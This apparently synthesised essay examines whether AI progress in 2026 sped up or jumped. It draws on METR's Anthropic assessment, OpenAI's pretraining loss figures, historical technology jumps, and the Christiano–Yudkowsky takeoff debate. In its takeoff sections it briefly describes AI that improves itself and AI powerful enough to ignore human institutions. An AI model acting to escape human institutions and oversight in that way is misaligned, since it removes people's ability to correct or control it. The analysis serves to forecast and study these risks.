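A more basic objection is that none of these scores has a natural unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay suggests that the 2024 speed-up could be an artefact shared by the index and the time horizon. The objection is stronger against a gradual acceleration than against a sharp break, because smoothly stretching the scale can turn any smooth curve into a straight line but can't remove a sudden bend. The bend might still come from the choice of tests, which favour what companies train their models to do.

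### METR's look inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would soon stop it.

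Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

The result also depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, one can argue that the only change was a step up with Claude Mythos, a new and more capable line of models. With internal models included, it is hard to deny that progress sped up, but there may also have been a step. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a company can get a step by building a much larger model, but it can't afford to do that every few months.

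### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain it. A model reads the first three words and gives every possible next word a probability. The better it expected "chocolate", the lower its loss:

*loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next word)*

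Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. At 0.76, it gave about 47%.

AI companies usually keep their models' loss figures secret. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November because he wanted companies to agree on shared limits based on them. The tests used a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to the digest in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

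Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

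The ratio is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the whole record, from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or 0.05 to 0.06 a year. The pace in 2026 is only about three times that average.

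There are also doubts about the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the slow years may look slower than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. He also objects that recent models train more on code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference.

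Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, since it had been falling steadily before. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased models at the end of the curve, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Each company tested its models on its own text, so only the slopes are comparable.

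### Why the measures disagree

If OpenAI's models suddenly began improving seven times as fast, other measures should show it. But METR has found no break in the trend of either the Epoch index or its own capability index in early 2026.

Kaplan's explanation is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but very different scores. oaoage's figures for four OpenAI models show the same problem.

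| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored below both reasoning models.

Three METR researchers offered a more specific explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Loss depends on how well a model predicts one token at a time. The capability tests let a model write any number of tokens, so a model that uses those tokens well can score well even if its loss hardly improves. The researchers hypothesise that the balance between these two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

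Ivanov's study estimates roughly how much AI progress isn't captured by loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than better prediction. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and the share may differ for closed models.

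The measures can therefore show different trends without any of them being wrong. If a company spends two years working mainly on reinforcement learning and the next year mainly on pretraining, its capability score could rise steadily throughout while its loss stays flat for two years and then falls sharply. OpenAI's record looks roughly like this.

### What caused the speed-ups?

The least dramatic explanation of OpenAI's curve is that several delayed improvements arrived together. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model's date matches the bend in METR's graph. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and then trained larger models with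 computing power it already had. This resembles catching up after a stall, which the jump formula deliberately ignores.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the Epoch index by company. Each company sped up once, with the pace of improvement roughly doubling at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet, so nostalgebraist asks why they should get the credit for such a similar one a year later. The blogger suggests instead that large-scale reasoning training came later at Anthropic.

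Reasoning training probably can't be the whole explanation. Kaplan reports that it hardly changes loss, yet Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Some of the gains from reasoning training also came before October 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, appeared in February 2025 and scored seven points above its predecessor with about the same loss.

METR prefers the third explanation, that AI is speeding up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might automate its own development, finds this largely convincing. He argues that computing power has grown no faster than before, while AI has rapidly increased the amount of useful research labour. If a shortage of computing power were already holding research back, the extra labour should have made little difference. He adds that some of the speed-up came from progress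 getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI labour contributed much has to attribute more of the speed-up to easier progress.

Delay is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI, because the flat years are visible in its data. AI assistance probably played a part at Anthropic, but most of the evidence that could show how much it contributed is secret. The explanations also lead to different predictions for 2027. If delay is the main cause, OpenAI's loss should start falling more slowly within a year or so, as the backlog runs out. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast pace should last or increase, including at companies that had no backlog.

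### What the jump formula gives for AI

When a metric changes pace without a jump, the formula becomes:

*lead over the old trend = (new pace ÷ old pace − 1) × years since the change*

By November 2026, OpenAI's loss had been falling at the new rate of 0.156 a year for about nine months. It fell by 0.117 in that time, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Subtracting the nine months leaves a lead of 4.6 years.

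| Measure | Change of pace | New pace ÷ old pace | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | autumn 2024 | about 2 | about 2 years by November 2026 |
| METR time horizon (in doublings) | start of 2024 | about 2 | about 2 years by the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's capability index | October 2025 | about 1.9 | about 1 year by November 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | about 7 | about 5 years by November 2026 |

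All four are changes in growth rate that fall short of a ten-year jump. Even on METR's steepest fit, which is ten times the old pace, OpenAI's lead would be under seven years. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, the lead would pass ten years in autumn 2027, but by then AI Impacts would probably be measuring new models against the faster trend.

As with ships and cotton gins, the size of the jump depends on which past trend is used. Loss fell by only 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, and at that rate the fall to 0.76 would be a jump of about 35 years. But GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 before o3 came out, so the jump is again about five years if we use the best loss at each date, as AI Impacts does with other records.

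The formula is also heavily biased against finding jumps in a field like AI. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the old pace for time horizons, ten years of progress is an improvement of:

*3.3^10 = about 150,000 times*

To count as a jump, a new model would have to beat the trend by a factor of 150,000. If the trend implied a time horizon of one hour, the model would need to complete a task that takes a person 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. The first atomic bombs were about 2,400 times as powerful by weight as the best chemical explosive. A gain that large in time horizons would equal only 6.5 years of progress, so it would not count as a jump.

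AI is therefore almost certain not to show a ten-year jump, and the lack of one is weak evidence about whether a new model could surprise people. Even a one-year jump in time horizons would mean that a model could complete tasks more than three times as long as expected.

### Do abilities arrive in surges?

A combined score can rise smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an April 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, looked for such sudden gains. The researchers asked workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found mainly a "rising tide", in which models gradually get better at most tasks together, rather than "crashing waves", in which models quickly go from failing to succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about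 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% a little over a year later.

Steady progress can seem sudden to someone who needs AI to meet a certain standard. Willison, a programmer, wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had been only incrementally better than earlier models, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems. A programmer who has to check and repair every piece of AI code may save no time, but can hand over whole projects once the code is usually right.

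### The mathematical problems of autumn 2026

Progress in mathematics has looked much more sudden. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

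Steady progress can produce a wave like this if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems, and their difficulty follows a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. An AI system starts at zero, gains one point of ability a month, and solves every problem at or below its level. It has solved none of them after 14 months, about two after 16, 50 after 20, and 98 after 24. Nearly all the solutions came within eight months, even though the system improved at a constant rate.

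If this is what happened, AI should have solved easier problems first, and rival companies should have solved the hard ones at about the same time. Both seem to be true. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Epoch AI's combined mathematics score was already rising faster after reasoning models arrived. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, came out on the same day.

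The underlying progress had sped up, however. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics came from a model with a loss of about 0.76. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI would have reached that level in the early 2030s. Reasoning training also contributed to the results, so the date can't be estimated exactly from loss alone. A threshold explains why so many problems were solved together, but this happened in 2026 because progress had sped up.

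The number of famous math problems solved may be the only measure on which AI has brought a ten-year jump. Four solutions in two months would qualify if mathematicians had previously solved fewer than four similarly famous problems per decade. But nobody keeps an agreed list of such problems, and choosing them after seeing which ones were solved makes the jump look bigger.

Even if OpenAI had published its loss earlier, few people could have predicted the date from it. People knew how far a plane had to fly to cross the Atlantic, but nobody knew what loss a model had to reach to prove famous conjectures. When the figures came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace of 2026, a company at 0.76 would reach that range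 in five or six months.

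## What can the historical record say about transformative AI?

History gives good reason to doubt that any one advance in AI will bring a century of progress at once, but much less reason to expect a slow transition. AI could change the world within a few years without a jump of that size. It could also do much of the research that improves it, which no earlier technology has done.

### The argument from past technologies

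People who expect AI to develop gradually often rely on an argument with three premises:

- Large jumps are rare in the history of technology.
- AI resembles the technologies in that history.
- Nobody has shown a special reason for AI to jump.

If all three are true, a large jump in AI is unlikely. AI Impacts reached roughly this conclusion in 2018 but called the question open. Its lead researcher, Grace, complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) that years of debate had changed few minds, and began a list of reasons to expect a jump. Grace found none of them very convincing, but suspected that the list was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed.

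AI Impacts called the rate of large jumps "extremely low" when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. In the fuller count, large jumps were less rare. Large, robust jumps seem to occur about once per thousand years of a technology's history, but perhaps one technology in ten has one at some point.

The first premise is still broadly right, but it rules out less than it seems to. If AI companies made ten years of progress in six months, few people would call that gradual, but the formula would give 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 years, which is just too little to count as a jump.

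Participants in a long online discussion in 2021 disagreed about the second premise. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that human intelligence has already taken over the world once, so anyone who knows that a new technology is a kind of general intelligence should stop asking how often technologies in general have huge effects. He compared continuing to ask to worrying, while standing in a bookshop, that it won't have a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

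The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that he would start from about a 5% chance of a sudden jump and look for a specific feature of AI that justified raising it. Nuclear weapons had such a feature, because they relied on new physics. Shah saw nothing similar in AI, which seemed to be improving as companies built larger versions of the same systems. His approach seems the better one, because the human brain shows that intelligence can have enormous effects, but not that the last steps towards it in a machine must be sudden.

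### How Sempere got from 10% to 30%

Sempere's study of 50 technologies shows how much judgement goes into such an adjustment. It put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at about 10%. For AI, Sempere raised this to 30%. Sempere also raised the yearly chance of a jump, assuming AI is a technology that jumps, from 1% to 2%. One possible reason was that GPT-3 might have been a jump. Sempere admitted to not doing this "in a principled way" and expected the figures to change with more thought.

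Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be:

*new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if AI will jump*

Raising a probability from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 30% (odds of 3 to 7) multiplies the odds by 3.9. Sempere in effect judged the evidence about AI to be roughly four times as likely for a technology that will jump as for one that won't. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities and other judgements of the evidence.

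| Starting chance | Evidence equally likely either way | Evidence 4 times likelier if AI will jump | Evidence 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Shah's starting point) | 5% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% (Sempere's rounded figure) | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| 24% (all of Sempere's "big" jumps) | 24% | 56% | 76% |

None of these numbers is unreasonable, and they run from 5% to 76%.

GPT-3 was also weak evidence, since its loss had followed the existing trend, though one reader noted that it could still have been a jump in reasoning or in writing code. Even a burst of spending might not have produced a ten-year jump. Another reader calculated that a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about a trillion dollars, 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. But the computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that such a project would have been just under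 four years ahead of the trend.

A jump in one area of AI may also be unimportant. The AI Impacts researcher who replied to Sempere thought a jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer would be no cause for alarm, unlike a jump in its ability to predict geopolitics.

### Reasons AI might be an exception

AI Impacts tested the third premise more carefully than the others. It collected eleven reasons to expect a jump in AI, replied to each, and listed what would change its mind.

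One argument for a sudden jump in AI comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. A small change in a brain may therefore produce a huge change in what it can do. AI Impacts replied that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build spacecraft, and that early humans may not have been dramatically better at surviving and reproducing than their relatives. Much of humans' later success may also have come from language and shared knowledge rather than cleverer individuals.

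Another argument for expecting a jump is that intelligence might depend on one simple insight, so that whoever finds it makes decades of progress at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare. The nearest thing to such an insight in recent AI is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism, so even this insight arrived in pieces.

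Software is also easy to copy, so one human-level AI could quickly become millions. AI Impacts replied that copying can make an existing jump bigger but can't create one. For example, a new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

AI may also have to be far better than people at some things before it is good enough at everything. A self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people usually combine new technology with their own skills long before it replaces them, as drivers did with satellite navigation. But it conceded that people can't combine some advantages with their own skills, such as a computer's speed, which doesn't help if a slow human still has to steer.

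Gradual progress may cross a threshold that makes a technology suddenly more useful. A boat that gets slightly better every year, for example, may one year become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered this argument with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful when its bullets reach 500 metres per second. If existing guns reach only 100, makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money hardly changes because buyers pay almost the full value of the improvement.

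That reply works only if gunmakers know where the threshold is. AI companies often don't know, as with the famous conjectures of autumn 2026.

A related reason is that people do nearly all the world's work, so AI going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could matter enormously. AI Impacts replied that people's abilities vary widely and that AI would pass them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if human ability turned out to span a very narrow range in something important. Mathematics now looks like a partial example. According to Patel, models could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, and about two years later one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward.

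### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano published the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would already be transforming the world. If investors would pay a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth paying half as much six months earlier to train one that could earn enormous profits.

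Christiano also thinks sudden successes are more common in small fields. Few people worked on aeroplanes before the Wright brothers because the first ones would be worth almost nothing. In a large industry such as computer chips or machine learning, many people are looking for improvements, so doing much better than they have usually takes a lot of work.

To make the disagreement testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

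AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when economic output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. It found only two, both before 3000 BC and one around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. But estimates of output before 3000 BC are little more than guesses, so the two cases are weak evidence that such jumps have happened.

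This test is easier to pass than it sounds. In Roodman's equation, in which the growth rate rises with output to the power *B*, each doubling takes less time than the one before:

*time for one doubling ÷ time for the next = 2^B*

An economy on such a path fails the test only if that ratio is above four, which requires *B* to be above 2. Roodman's estimate was 0.55, and Kremer's simplest model uses 1. Both values count as slow under the test, even though they imply infinite output by a fixed date.

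The test can also give the opposite result for a technology that grows steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually but have little effect on the economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose the rest of the economy produces a constant 100 units a year, while AI's output quadruples every year from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256. Total output more than doubles in the last year, from 164 to 356, but it grew by less than two-thirds over the previous four years. This economy fails the test even though AI grew at a constant rate.

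Christiano thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, but he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance when Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarised the debate.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay section by section. He agreed that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He argued that no company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He added that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not planes that flew 80% slower.

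A small change can matter this much when a process's output becomes its input. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after 10,000 rounds, whereas an average of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves itself to cross a similar threshold, perhaps within days or hours.

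He also rejected Christiano's answer about evolution, which was much the same as AI Impacts'. Christiano had said that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky argued that a few genetic changes to an ape were enough to open up physics, chemistry and engineering all at once, so such a change is possible whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's side can accept this and still doubt that developers will stumble on such a change before weaker systems have become valuable.

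Their clearest disagreement was about the economy. Yudkowsky expected output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore human institutions. He thought laws and slow organisations would hold back anything weaker. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, but getting one approved took far longer.

Five years later, Christiano and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. As Christiano expected, companies have invested heavily, weaker models have found hundreds of millions of users, and broad measures of ability have mostly changed pace without large jumps. But AI was proving famous theorems while its effect on productivity was still hard to find, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. World output grows by only about 3% a year. If AI doubled it during 2028, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own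 test.

### Smooth curves that surprise everyone

A reader of Sempere's study made a more basic objection, that whether progress is smooth hardly matters. The reader argued that with enough hindsight and variables, a researcher can make almost anything look smooth, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic, and that a few specialists tracking a rising number doesn't help everyone else. The reader suggested asking how sudden a change was for the groups that had to respond to it. The Aztecs, for example, experienced European ships as a sudden change, even though the ships had improved step by step.

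Sempere answered that the study had not explained away sudden changes, so this criticism didn't apply. Radar, for example, had improved version by version, but Sempere still counted it as a sudden change, partly because it soon made German submarines much less effective. If the study had wrongly moved some jumps into the smaller categories, the true share of big ones would be above 24%.

This is a fair defence of Sempere's count, but it relies on a looser meaning of "jump". The objection still applies to AI Impacts' formula, which by design excludes how much time people have to react. Suppose an infection doubles every three days. A hundred cases become about 100,000 in a month, which is a jump of zero years under the formula. A government that needs six weeks to organise testing will be overwhelmed, even if its statisticians predicted every day's figure correctly.

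Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It reports Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their value, to being able to do all of them, and up to another year to become clearly superhuman. A company might be able to change its plans in that time, but many countries take longer to pass and enforce a major law.

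### What if AI does the research?

Sempere also noted that the historical figures may apply only while humans do the research. Some earlier machines helped to improve themselves, as when steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people still did the inventing.

In 2018, AI Impacts was not persuaded that self-improvement would make AI an exception. It argued that technologies and economies are full of feedback loops, but that these very rarely run fast enough and long enough to dominate. It said strong evidence of an unusually fast and lasting loop would change its mind.

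Patel now thinks such a loop is close. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, along with figures from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000. The companies' figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, but they don't measure how much this speeds up research.

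Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. Current models are best at well-defined problems whose answers someone can check, and they persistently try many combinations of known ideas. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little sign of AI asking deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anybody understands why.

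Critics doubt that AI research is so easy to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu argues that most of the difficulty is in choosing a good measure of progress. Patel suggests using several, such as pretraining loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model can solve, and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Wu's concern is reasonable, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning models but did worse on tests of ability. Using several measures reduces the risk of being misled by a poor one, but doesn't remove it.

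### Computing power and harder problems

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the loop will probably stall. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that for it to continue, better AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use AI companies' fixed computing power and roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Efficiency would have to improve tenfold many times over before the gains faded. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years.

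A simple calculation shows why people can disagree so much. Each time AI becomes twice as efficient, two things change. It can do more research, and the easiest improvements have gone, so the next doubling is harder:

*time for next doubling = time for last doubling × increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed*

The numbers below are hypothetical, and the first doubling always takes 12 months.

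| Each doubling makes the next one | Each doubling makes research | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as hard | 2 times as fast | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| 1.5 times as hard | 1.4 times as fast | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 2.5 times as hard | 2 times as fast | 12, 15, 19, 23 |

In the first row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of them would fit into four years if nothing else slowed progress. The second row differs only in that research speeds up less, perhaps because the extra AI researchers have to share the same computers for their experiments. This difference alone makes each doubling take longer than the last.

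Economic history offers some support for Erdil. Faster gins left planters short of pickers, and electric motors were of limited use in factories built around steam. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes work by economists who found that research is getting harder in many fields, with progress per unit of research effort halving about every 13 years. That trend alone wouldn't stop AI, though, because doubling research effort every 13 years would offset it. This requires growth of only about 5.5% a year, and AI can add research labour much faster than that.

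Computing power is the more serious limit. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would soon stop the acceleration, but twice the old pace is far slower than ten years of progress in six months. A shortage of computers for experiments might not matter until progress is much faster.

Even a very capable AI might not transform the economy by itself. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the guests argues that the Industrial Revolution combined more horsepower with simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Similarly broad changes may have to accompany AI.

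### How each camp uses history

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think disagreements like this one have less to do with technical facts than with assumptions about history. They call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics".

Transformationalists tend to see the history of technology as one long acceleration. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but argues that a steeper one always replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly in the 1900s, when he used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

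Skeptics have made similar mistakes. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stop growing at around 72% of people, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

Both kinds of error are easy to make, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. On the usual S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At 1% of the limit, the rate is still 99% of its original value, a difference no ordinary dataset could detect. Any forecast of where AI will level off therefore relies on something other than the curve so far.

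Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone predicting transformation bears a heavy burden of proof and that science can't settle the central questions. The first point is reasonable for confident predictions about distant dates. The second is too strong, because evidence already bears on some of the arguments they describe. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that models trained on human work would not outperform humans, but they now have in mathematics. Other researchers warned that training AI on its own output would ruin it. But Patel reports that a study he commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and that AI-generated data was one of the main improvements.

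### Forecasts in November 2026

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | over 50% that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | about one in three for superintelligence within a year, if companies don't slow down |
| Dwarkesh Patel | superintelligence by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | about 20% that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029; full automation by 2040 as a median |

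Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, debated Erdil on Patel's podcast. Both thought that even a 20% chance called for serious planning.

Christiano's forecast in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) is the most striking, because he had long been the leading advocate of gradual change. Mowshowitz also quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) as now seeing very little chance that the transition will look smooth. He may still hold his old argument, since AI that speeds up its own development could pass through every intermediate stage too quickly for anyone to respond.

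These forecasts are not independent, since several people revised theirs after the same METR report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thinks many of them were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot, so plans should allow for both superintelligence in 2027 and a much longer wait.
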